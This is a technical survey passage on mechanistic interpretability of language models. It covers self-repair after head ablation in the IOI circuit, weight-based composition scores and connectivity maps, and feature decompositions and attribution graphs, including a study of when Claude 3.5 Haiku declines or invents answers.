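Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens of Pythia's training data. They replaced each head's output with its output from unrelated text, a method called resample ablation, and measured:

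self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution to it

If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely between tokens. The rest of the model sometimes made up for almost none of a removed head's contribution and sometimes overcompensated, so that removing a helpful head raised the logit of the right token. For L20H14 in Pythia-410M, the size of the head's contribution did not predict how much removing it mattered.

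Some self-repair does not require any later component to change its output. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a scaling factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that points in the same direction as the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, and the remaining logits grow:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct contribution

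Suppose the original logit is 15, the removed head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of the repair of direct contributions. In an IOI experiment, where the logit difference is about 3, the same change in scale would add only 0.06.

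They also traced part of the repair to a small number of MLP neurons, which differed from prompt to prompt. These neurons normally counteract an earlier head's output. When that head is removed, they counteract less, which partly offsets the loss.

### Where the repair comes from in IOI

Copy suppression causes self-repair in the same way, since L10H7 and L11H10 in GPT-2 small have less to suppress once the name movers are gone. To measure how much of the repair this explains, McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference before the removal (x) and after it (y):

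head's share of self-repair = (y − x) / sum of (y − x) over all the later heads

Suppose a negative head goes from −2 to −1 and a backup head goes from 0 to 1.5. The negative head then accounts for 1 / 2.5, or 40%, of the repair. The 39% figure for L10H7 and L11H10 is calculated the same way. It is a share of the net change among later heads, so it excludes repair by normalisation and MLP blocks.

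Backup heads copy the names they attend to, but they attend less to a name when the name movers predict it. Removing the name movers therefore makes the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and copy it more strongly.

It is less clear which part of the name movers' output holds the backup heads back. When McDougall and colleagues edited the changes that reached the backup heads' queries, removing the direction that raises the logit of "Mary" made little difference to most of those heads, so some other part of the output must matter more.

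### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

A backup head that contributes nothing in the intact model looks the same as an irrelevant head. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that measurements of individual components in the intact model can fail to distinguish the two. Their method, CoAx, measures the effect of removing each candidate twice, once with the main heads present and once with them gone, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows:

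growth = size of the effect with the main heads gone − size of the effect with them present

They measure the size of an effect by how unevenly the removal changes the logits, giving more weight to tokens that had high probability in the intact model. This doesn't require knowing the right answer.

CoAx is closely related to the interaction score. With one main head, the change in the candidate's effect on each logit equals the joint effect minus the two separate effects. With several main heads, the change is the sum of all the interactions that link the candidate to them. Testing every combination would take an enormous number of runs, but CoAx needs only two for each candidate, plus two that all candidates share.

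Gong and colleagues tested whether the method could pick out the eight known backup heads in IOI from 141 candidates. They scored each ranking by its AUC, the chance that it places a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

| What the ranking uses | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.60 |
| Best of the other scores from the intact model | 0.67 |
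| Effect of removing the head after the name movers | 0.76 |
| Growth in the effect (CoAx) | 0.94 |
| Change in the head's direct contribution to the logit difference | 0.97 |

The last method did best, but it requires knowing both names. The test also favours it because it resembles the way Wang and colleagues identified the backup heads. CoAx's average precision, which penalises mistakes near the top of a ranking more heavily, was only 0.56, so its list of likely backups includes heads that are not backups.

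The result depends on which heads are removed. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the researchers chose the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of 0.40. Holding the normalisation factors at their original values raised the AUC for the name movers to 0.98, so normalisation does not explain the result either.

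In these experiments, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals combined. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Holding the backups there removed the 1.11 they had gained, so other parts of the model seem to have made up for about half of that loss.

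The evidence that CoAx finds a complete set of backups is weaker. Removing its top eight heads along with the name movers gave a logit difference 0.99 away from the result of removing the eight known backups. The gap for eight random heads was 1.24, not much worse. In separate tests of four kinds of heads, the CoAx ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the induction heads CoAx selected completed a circuit better than random heads did, but they beat the model's next strongest induction heads in only five.

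### Repair as opposition that was already there

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much apparent repair is a fixed response to the removed signal, and that the intact model also has this response. Words such as "backup" suggest instead that a component switches on when another fails.

They gave four instruction-tuned models (7 to 9 billion parameters) pairs of statements that differed in one detail, and asked whether each statement was true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers then varied the signal from these core neurons using a dose λ. A core neuron keeps its normal activation at λ = 1, takes its activation from the opposite statement at λ = −1, and has an activation halfway between the two at λ = 0.

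They measured how much various later neurons and other small units supported the right verdict at each dose, and fitted a straight line:

contribution = own + γ · λ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the core signal is neutral, and γ is how strongly it responds to that signal. A unit with a negative γ opposes the core and is called a counterweight. One such neuron in Gemma-2-9B has a γ of −0.73 and an own contribution of −0.33 on true statements. The line puts its contribution at −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 with the core signal neutral and +0.40 with the signal reversed. The neuron opposes the core throughout, but a researcher who saw only the first and last values might think it had changed roles to restore the answer.

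Of 81 units that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. The lines fitted to three points predicted contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well, but curves through the same points predicted them better, so the response is smooth but only roughly linear. It levelled off once the dose went beyond a full reversal.

Ahmad and colleagues then varied the signal from L9H6 and L9H9, two of the three name movers in IOI. Seven of the ten later heads they tested followed a line, all with negative slopes. L10H7, a negative head, had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13, for the backup head L11H2. The other negative head, L11H10, followed a line only once the researchers controlled L10H7 as well, because much of its response came through L10H7.

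This account fits L10H7 better than the backup heads. Only four of the eight known backups followed the line. Two showed no measurable response, and the other two are in the same layer as L9H6 and L9H9, so they cannot respond to those heads. The four slopes also seem too small to explain a rise of 1.11 in the backups' total contribution, although that experiment removed all three name movers and measured only direct contributions.

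The disagreement with Gong and colleagues is smaller than the terms suggest. Suppose a head has an own contribution of 0.5 and a γ of −0.5. It contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.5 once the core signal is neutral. CoAx would identify it as a dormant backup, and it would also fit the line perfectly. Both studies also found gradual responses, since the backups in IOI contributed more as more name movers were removed. For the units that fit it, the dose account does rule out a threshold below which the unit does nothing.

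The accounts differ more clearly on normalisation. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the changes they checked, far below the 30% that Rushing and Nanda suggest. Much of the gap probably comes from the interventions used, because replacing an activation with its value from a matched statement does not necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream, whereas replacing a head's output with its output on unrelated text usually does.

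### Dividing repair among its sources

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided the repair in IOI into three parts, in models of different sizes. They zeroed heads that copy the right name, which they call retrieval heads, and split the resulting fall in the logit difference as follows:

H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution that the ablation removes, and H is the drop that remains at the output. The other terms describe the repair. R is the reduction in suppression from copy-suppression heads, B is the net change across all other heads and MLP blocks, and N is the effect of final normalisation.

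In GPT-2 XL, zeroing ten retrieval heads produced 0.97 of repair, made up of 0.32 released suppression, 0.51 backup response and 0.14 normalisation. Leaving out normalisation, released suppression made up 39% of the repair, which matches McDougall and colleagues' figure for GPT-2 small. The match probably means little, because the share depends on the number of heads removed. When 20 or more heads were zeroed, the backup response was at least twice as large as the released suppression.

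To compare Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues adjusted the ablations so that each removed a contribution of about 0.8.

| Model | Removed (D) | Released suppression (R) | Backup response (B) | Normalisation (N) | Remaining fall (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
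| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models repaired all of the damage and slightly more, while the three larger ones repaired a third to a half of it. The source of the repair did not follow a simple trend with size. Released suppression was the main source only in the smallest model. In the next two, nearly all of the repair came from the backup response, and in Pythia-1B the suppression heads lowered the right name's advantage a little further.

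The larger models can have backup heads even when their net response is small. When Gupta and colleagues held the main backup heads in Pythia-12B at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.30, although the net response of all the remaining heads was only 0.07. In Pythia-2.8B, the same intervention lowered it by a further 0.84. They suggest, but did not test, that some heads may worsen the damage while others repair it, so the changes partly cancel. The main backup response came from a single head in Pythia-1B and was spread across 34 heads in Pythia-12B.

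Another test casts doubt on whether backup heads respond directly to the heads they replace. The researchers removed the retrieval heads' output from the input to selected later heads but left it in place for the rest of the model. The copy-suppression heads still reduced their suppression, but the backup heads barely responded. In GPT-2 small, however, McDougall and colleagues found weights through which the name movers' output could directly reduce the backup heads' attention to names. Either the models differ, or this direct link is only a small part of what activates the backup heads.

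Repair also matters for compressing models. When Gupta and colleagues crudely rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, the heads' contribution to the logit difference fell by 1.70, but the logit difference itself fell by only 0.54. With better rounding, the share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B, though it did not rise steadily with model size. The study covered only IOI and always left the copy-suppression heads intact, so it is unclear whether compression in practice follows the same pattern.

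### How the choice of ablation changes the result

Ablating the same head can trigger different amounts of repair depending on whether the ablation is zero, mean or resample. Rushing and Nanda compared the three methods on L11H2 in Pythia-160M, using the tokens where the head contributed most. Zero ablation reduced the normalisation factor on every token, mean ablation on 99% and resample ablation on 91%. For another head in the last layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of a token that the head had been supporting. No attention head or MLP block in that model could have responded to the removal, so normalisation must have caused the increase.

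The dose account identifies a further problem. Replacing an activation with a value v is equivalent to the dose

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the average of the activations on the two matched prompts, and Δ is the other prompt's activation minus this one's. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner, so m is 5. For the true statement, Δ is −2, and setting the activation to zero gives a dose of −5, well beyond a full reversal. For the false statement, Δ is +2 and the dose is +5, which strengthens the neuron's normal signal instead of removing it.

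Mean ablation is closer to a neutral dose on average but can still miss it on individual prompts. Ahmad and colleagues found that in IOI, it went beyond the range between the two matched prompts in 40% of pairs for L9H6 but only 8% for L9H9. Studies that remove these heads on the same sentences can therefore reach different conclusions about repair because their removals differ in strength.

To remove the information that distinguishes two prompts, replacing a component's activation with the midpoint of its activations on the two prompts is better than using zero or a general average. This requires matched prompts, which are easy to construct for IOI or true and false statements but rarely available for ordinary text. For ordinary text, resample ablation avoids the most extreme changes in scale, but the size of the intervention depends on the text that supplies the replacement. Researchers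 therefore need to average over many replacements before attributing differences in repair to the model.

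## Connections read from the model's weights

Ablation and patching measure what a model does on particular prompts. The weights are the same for every prompt, so examining them can reveal connections that nobody has thought to test. Each head's weights, set during training, determine which directions of the residual stream it reads from and writes to. If a later head reads from directions that an earlier head writes to, the earlier head can pass information to it.

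### Three routes from one head to another

A later head can read an earlier head's output through its queries, keys or values. Inhibition heads feed the queries of name movers, previous-token heads feed the keys of induction heads, and duplicate-token heads feed the values of inhibition heads. When the connection is through values, the earlier head moves information and the later head moves it again, so the two act like one extra head with its own attention pattern, which Elhage and colleagues call a "virtual attention head".

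They measure all three routes with a composition score:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ · ‖W‖)

W is the writer's output-value matrix. R is the reader's query-key matrix for the key route, the transpose of that matrix for the query route, and the reader's output-value matrix for the value route. RW applies the writer's matrix first, then the reader's. The bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is 0 if the reader picks up nothing the writer can write, and 1 only if the writer uses a single direction and the reader reads only that direction.

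For example, suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the writer writes with strength 3 along the first and strength 1 along the second:

W = [3 0; 0 1], so ‖W‖ = √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.16

The reader reads one direction with strength 1, so ‖R‖ = 1.

| Direction the reader reads | ‖RW‖ | C | C² |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dimension | 3 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Halfway between the two | 2.24 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
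| Second dimension | 1 | 0.32 | 0.1 |

If the reader's direction were random, C² would average 0.5, which is one divided by the number of dimensions (two). Richard Wang (2026), who was not involved in the IOI study, proves in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* that this average is 1/d for any two matrices in a d-dimensional stream. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so the chance level of C is about √(1/768), or 0.036, and a score that looks tiny can be well above chance.

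In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, the score revealed the route through the keys from a previous-token head to the induction heads. A software bug hid some other connections, and the corrected figures show that two induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### Narrow channels between inhibition and mover heads

The score is harder to use in larger models. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found that heads known to interact in GPT-2 small did not reliably score higher than random heads. Wang's formula for the score suggests why:

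C² = Σ pₖ · qₗ · cos²θₖₗ

Here pₖ is the share of the reader's squared strength on its k-th direction, qₗ is the writer's share on its l-th direction, and θₖₗ is the angle between those two directions. Suppose each head has 64 equally strong directions, and the two heads have exactly one direction in common, with all other pairs at right angles. Then C² is 1/64 × 1/64, so C is about 0.016. This is less than half the chance level, even though the shared direction could carry a signal perfectly.

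Merullo and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, which splits a head's matrix into 64 parts that each read one direction and write one direction. In the example, the writer's shared part alone scores 0.125, more than three times the chance level.

When each part of the four inhibition heads was scored against the queries of the name mover L9H9, one or two parts of each head stood out. In L8H6, the best part scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's parts. The duplicate-token head L3H0 also had two parts that closely matched the inhibition heads' values. Not every connection is concentrated in so few parts, since none stood out in the key route from the previous-token head L4H11 to the induction head L5H5.

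To test the channels, Merullo and colleagues deleted one part at a time from the weights and measured how much more L9H9 attended to the right name than to the wrong one. Deleting the best-matching part of an inhibition head usually lowered this difference by 7% to 14%, though deleting L7H3's had little effect. Keeping only the best-matching part of each inhibition head left a difference of 0.3, compared with 0.7 in the intact model. Keeping only the strongest part of each head left 0.04, so L9H9 relies on directions other than the ones these heads write to most strongly.

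The channels carry information about position. When the researchers replaced L8H10's output with a multiple of its channel direction, they could make L9H9 attend less to either the first name or the second, regardless of which was correct. Patching the channels between matched sentences removed 97.5% of the logit difference, though it reversed the model's preference in only 35% of cases.

### Finding the missing item in a list

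Merullo and colleagues then tested the channels on a list-recall task. The prompt lists several objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to name the missing one. GPT-2 small does worse on longer lists and tends to choose the last object. The inhibition heads attend to the repeated objects, just as they attend to the repeated name in IOI.

The researchers varied the signal along three of the channel directions and recorded which object L9H9 attended to. Each position in the list had its own region of this three-dimensional space. When the list had around nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began to break up.

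Next, the researchers set the signal to the region that corresponds to the missing object's position. Accuracy with three objects rose from 64% to 86%. With eight objects it reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. This shows that channels found in sentences about names can also select objects in a list. The experiment is not a practical repair, because it changed activations rather than weights and the researchers had to know the answer to choose the region.

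The crowded regions might explain why the model fails on long lists. If so, the items interfere with one another inside a narrow shared channel, even though the whole stream has 768 dimensions. But longer lists also contain more wrong answers to choose from, and the experiment does not separate these two causes.

### Comparing subspaces without their strengths

A few strong directions can also dominate the composition score, and routine rescaling of the weights can change it. To address this, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) uses a measure that ignores strength and adds up the squared cosines of the angles between two heads' subspaces. In GPT-2 small, the measure runs from 0 to 64, with a chance level of about 5.3.

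They ranked all pairs of heads and checked how well the top pairs picked out 36 heads with known roles. On a scale from 0 to 1, their measure averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. A random ranking would get about 0.25, since 36 is a quarter of the model's 144 heads, so the composition score barely beat chance on this test.

One of the highest-ranked pairs connects L10H7 to the queries of L11H10, which matches the interaction McDougall and colleagues found between these heads by ablation. But none of the 20 highest-ranked value connections joins a duplicate-token head to an inhibition head, although that link is an established part of the IOI circuit.

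### A map of every pair

Wang applied the composition score to every possible connection in seven models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, which makes 28,512 connections across the three routes. Including MLP neurons brings the total to 633 million.

For each pair of heads, Wang calculated how far C² was from its chance level:

z = (C² − 1/d) / (standard deviation of C² under random orientation)

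A connection with z of at least 2 is "super-coupled", and one with z of −2 or less is "avoidant", meaning that the heads overlap less than chance would predict. The table gives the percentage of connections in each category.

| Model | Keys, above / below | Queries, above / below | Values, above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, untrained | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| GPT-2 small | 55 / 34 | 61 / 27 | 25 / 65 |
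| GPT-2 large | 63 / 23 | 70 / 15 | 32 / 51 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55 / 14 | 52 / 12 | 27 / 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84 / 4 | 50 / 10 | 31 / 50 |

Averaged over the three routes, 70% to 89% of connections in each trained model fell outside the two limits. Training clearly arranges heads in relation to one another, but a large z does not mean a large overlap. One connection from L4H7 to L8H10 has a z of 15.7, and complete separation would give −36, so C² is only about 1.4 times its chance level and C is 0.043 instead of 0.036.

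Wang also followed the connections through the training of Pythia-160M.

| Training step | Keys, above / below | Queries, above / below | Values, above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
| 1,000 | 61 / 0 | 73 / 0 | 15 / 7 |
| 4,000 | 48 / 17 | 66 / 8 | 22 / 45 |
| 143,000 | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |

Most of the overlap develops before most of the separation. Pythia-2.8B followed the same order. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) reports a similar change in a small model, where the induction heads' key scores with unrelated first-layer heads fell in later stages of training.

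### Removing a group of 30 heads

Nearly half of the connections in GPT-2 small are super-coupled, so that label doesn't pick out the important ones. Wang instead compared each connection with others that used the same route and spanned the same number of layers, and kept the 1,051 strongest outliers. A standard clustering algorithm then sorted the connected heads into five groups.

One group of 30 heads contained all five of the model's strongest induction heads and two of the three IOI name movers, L9H6 and L9H9. L4H11 had the highest key score with each of the five induction heads. The whole-matrix score thus detected this link, although Merullo and colleagues saw no part of it that stood out, perhaps because it is spread over many directions.

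To test the group, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The drop in loss from the first half to the second measures how much the model gains from copying. Wang then replaced the heads' outputs with averages and measured how much of this gain disappeared.

| Heads removed | Number | Copying lost | Median for matched random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
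| L4H11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Rest of the group | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| L4H11 and the rest | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Whole group | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

The random sets matched the group's number of heads in each layer. Still, comparing 94.7% with 1.9% overstates what the clustering found, because the group includes five heads already known to perform induction. The 72.9% for the other 25 is better evidence that clustering by weights found something new. Some of these heads may be backups and others may supply the induction heads' inputs, as the large joint effect of L4H11 and the other 24 suggests.

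The result was about as clear in GPT-2 medium, where removing a 47-head group eliminated 93.4% of copying and removing random sets eliminated 2.0%. In other models, the groups or the controls were less informative. The group in Pythia-2.8B contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. In GPT-Neo-125M, removing random heads from outside the group eliminated 63.5% of copying. Wang tested only the group containing the induction heads, so the function of the other groups is unknown.

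### Deleting two directions from the whole model

The map can also show which directions many components use. Wang combined all the heads' reading and writing matrices with the embedding and unembedding matrices, giving each equal weight, and found the ten most heavily used directions. Wang then chose the two of these that carried the most positional information relative to token information. Pythia has no position embeddings to compare with, so for those models Wang also used activations from random text to make the choice.

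Wang then removed both directions from the residual stream before every layer and before the unembedding.

| Model | Copying lost | Rise in loss on ordinary text | Copying lost with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 nats | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 nats | 1.3% |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 nats | 0.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 95.8% | 8.1 nats | 3.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 nats | 0.2% |
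| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 nats | 0.2% |

Wang calls these two directions the "induction-critical subspace". Copying depends on them, but so does much else that the model does. Even the smallest rise in loss, 1.3 nats, typically cuts the probability of the actual next token to about 27% of its previous value. A model that guessed evenly among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats, so a rise of 9.7 leaves Pythia-2.8B with almost no ability to predict text.

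Removing the 30 heads from GPT-2 small was more selective than deleting the two directions. It reduced copying slightly more, but raised the loss on ordinary text by only 0.51 nats.

Random directions are also a weak control, because most of them carry little information. Wang made a tougher comparison with the two directions along which the model's activations vary most. In the GPT-2 models, deleting those two harmed performance on ordinary text more than twice as much as deleting Wang's directions, while reducing copying by a similar amount. In the Pythia models, it harmed performance on ordinary text less, but also reduced copying less.

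The choice of directions matters. In Pythia-160M, deleting the two most heavily used directions, chosen without regard to position, destroyed only 46% of copying. Many computations besides induction need to track where tokens occur, so the two position-related directions look more like a shared mechanism for handling position than a channel reserved for induction.

### Possible channels and actual use

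Wang describes the map as showing "potential connectivity, not traffic". *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason a channel might carry nothing. Weights have no effect on an input that has no activity in the directions they read from.

Merullo and colleagues found from the weights that, of all the earlier heads, L8H3 has the part that best matches L9H9's queries. Yet deleting that part changed L9H9's attention on IOI by less than 0.01. On other text, L8H3 attends to words that could plausibly come next. After "I am reading the", for example, it attends more to an earlier "book" than it would after a verb that does not fit. Adding a large multiple of its channel direction to the residual stream raised L9H9's attention to such words only from 9% to 12% on average, and the results were inconsistent. The weights were enough to infer that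 L8H3 could influence L9H9, but they were little help in predicting when or how much.

Aligned weights sometimes predict which neurons are active together. Wang found 2,066 pairs of neurons in GPT-2 small in which the direction one neuron writes and the direction the other reads have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, when almost none would be expected by chance. On ordinary text, the activations of these pairs had a median correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. The correlation does not show that one neuron activates the other.

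Researchers can combine weights with activations to find out which channels a prompt uses. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) splits GPT-2's query-key matrices into directions and uses them to trace signals between heads on IOI prompts. Changing most of the connections it identified affected the model's performance on the task.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) refines this approach. It pairs each earlier component's output with each direction that the later head reads, then ranks the pairs by their effect on an attention weight in a given prompt. It also accounts for rotary position embeddings, which make the match between a query and a key depend on the distance between their positions. Pythia uses these embeddings, but Wang's score leaves out their effect.

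### What low alignment means

If an earlier head writes mostly outside the directions that a later head reads, most changes in the earlier head's output will not directly affect the later head. Low alignment is therefore some evidence that the earlier head does not disturb the later one, but weaker evidence that the two never interact.

One reason is that two heads with a low score can still have a useful channel between them. In the earlier example of two heads that share one direction out of 64, z would be about −40, so the pair would count as strongly avoidant on Wang's map, but a strong signal along the shared direction would still pass between them. Information can also travel indirectly, through an MLP block or another head.

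Heads can also interfere without reading each other's output, as when they promote different answers to a conflict prompt. Heads in the same layer cannot read each other, but their outputs can reinforce or oppose one another. To detect this, researchers would have to compare what the two heads write, including the sign, which the composition score discards.

It is also unclear why so many pairs become separated during training. Training may push heads apart because overlap causes errors, or heads may separate simply because they specialise. In GPT-2 small, the avoidant pairs are concentrated in layers 7 to 11, where many heads may be contributing directly to the final prediction rather than passing information to each other. In a small language model with 67 million parameters, Bushnaq and colleagues found that the heads that attend to the previous token move information through largely separate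 subspaces, which could be a division of labour.

Wang's experiments remove heads and directions, so they do not distinguish between these explanations. A more direct test would rotate part of one head's output into the directions an avoidant partner reads, while keeping the head's direct effect on the logits the same. If separation prevents interference, this rotation should harm predictions more than an equally large one into directions the partner does not read.

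## Splitting heads and layers into finer features

Two circuits that use the same attention head may rely on the same computation within it or on different ones. L10H2 in GPT-2 small is a backup head in IOI, but in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that it also copies digits from earlier in a text, as in "Image 2/8" followed by "Image 5/8", and helps predict the random-looking characters at the end of a web address. When they ablated the heads in layer 10 one at a time, L10H2 had the largest effect on the loss in both tasks.

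A comparison of circuits would therefore list L10H2 as shared by the two tasks. Researchers have to split the head's output into smaller units to find out whether the tasks have anything else in common.

### More features than dimensions

A feature here is a direction in the model's activations that represents one thing, such as "the next token is a digit from earlier". Models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention research, attributes this to sparsity, since possible features far outnumber dimensions but only a few are active at any moment.

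Suppose a head can write in only two dimensions but has three jobs: copying a digit, continuing a web address and closing a bracket. It writes each job's output along a separate direction, and the three directions are 120 degrees apart. Later components measure how active each job is by taking the dot product of the head's output with that job's direction.

| Active jobs | Digit | Web address | Bracket |
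|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Digit and web address | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

If later components ignore negative values, a job that is active alone causes no interference. When two jobs are active together, each comes through at half strength. Two circuits can therefore use the same head without affecting each other on most text, but they interfere on the rare text where both are active.

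A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to find such directions. It rewrites an activation as

activation = f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + … + constant + error

Each d is a learned direction and each f is its strength. Training rewards accurate reconstruction while keeping most strengths at zero. The full set of directions, called the dictionary, usually has many more directions than there are dimensions.

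### How many jobs a head has

Kissane and colleagues trained an autoencoder on each attention layer of GPT-2 small, using the outputs of all 12 heads together. They used each head's part of a feature's direction to estimate how much that head contributes to the feature, then inspected the ten features most closely associated with each of the 144 heads. All ten features were closely related for only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two jobs.

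The estimate relies on human judgement, and a person could miss what ten features have in common. Ablating L10H2 is a useful check because it doesn't depend on an autoencoder.

Heads with the same label can also differ. L5H1 and L5H5 are both induction heads, but their features suggested that L5H1 needs a longer match. On random repeated tokens, L5H1's average attention to the token that should come next rose from under 0.3 to over 0.7 once at least two preceding tokens matched. L5H5's was already 0.7 with one matching token. When the researchers changed a token in real text so that only one preceding token still matched, L5H1's attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's was still 0.43.

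Features also helped explain the position signal in IOI, which Wang and colleagues had left open. Three features in layer 5 respond to a repeated name depending on whether it first appeared before or after "and". To test this, Kissane and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered sentences. Changing the names and adding filler text, but keeping the repeated name on the same side of "and", preserved 93% of the logit difference. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%.

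Strings of random repeated tokens have no such sentence structure, so the induction layers probably send different information on the two tasks. However, these features describe whole layers, so they do not show that any one induction head sends both kinds of information.

### One job in several heads

A single job can also be spread across heads. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a replacement for each attention layer, made of many small units that each write in only one direction. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace a layer's 12 heads, with 64 active at each token.

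About a quarter of the units corresponded to parts of several original heads. One predicts "you" when the current token, such as "thank", came before "you" earlier in the text. Its function is split almost equally between L5H0 and L5H7, so removing either head would probably remove only part of it. The one-quarter figure describes the trained replacement, though, and a different replacement might divide the heads' functions differently.

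Other units specialise in last names, abbreviations or Italian text, although all perform induction. A larger replacement for Llama-3.1-8B produced units for arithmetic. On "36+62=", three of them together carry enough information to identify the first number as 36, because one indicates that it lies between 27 and 43, another that its last digit is 4, 5 or 6, and the third that its last digit is 6, 7 or 8.

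### From features to attribution graphs

To trace how features interact, researchers also need a replacement for the MLP blocks. A transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from its input, using a small number of active features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They build an attribution graph for a prompt as follows:

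1. Train the transcoder on a wide range of text. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, has 30 million features, of which 235 are active at an average token.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, then fix its attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values from that run.
3. Replace the MLP blocks with the active features. At each position and layer, add an "error node" that supplies whatever the features miss, so that the output matches the original exactly.
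4. Calculate each feature's direct effect on every later feature and on the output. A feature with activation 2 and a connecting weight of 1.5 contributes 3. With the attention patterns and normalisation fixed, these contributions simply add up.
5. Discard the features and connections with little influence on the answer, and group similar features by hand.
6. Change a group's activations in the original model, and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

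In an 18-layer test model, the graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" had two main paths. One started from "plays" and "sport" and promoted sports in general, while the other started from the name and promoted basketball. Suppressing either path greatly weakened the answer but affected the other path less. This fits Chughtai and colleagues' account, in which separate contributions add up to the remembered fact.

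### Familiar names and the default refusal

In a companion study, the same Anthropic group used these graphs to investigate why Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes declines to answer and sometimes invents an answer. They asked the model which sport Michael Batkin, an unknown name, plays. Features related to sport promoted naming one, but a stronger group of "can't answer" features led the model to produce an apology. Features that respond to almost any chat prompt activate the "can't answer" group, so declining seems to be the default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen that group further. Without the chat format, the model continued the sentence by naming pickleball as Batkin's sport.

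When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers inhibit the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features. Recognising the name therefore weakens the circuit that promotes declining to answer, while another circuit promotes giving an answer.

When the researchers activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport, such as chess. When they inhibited those features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

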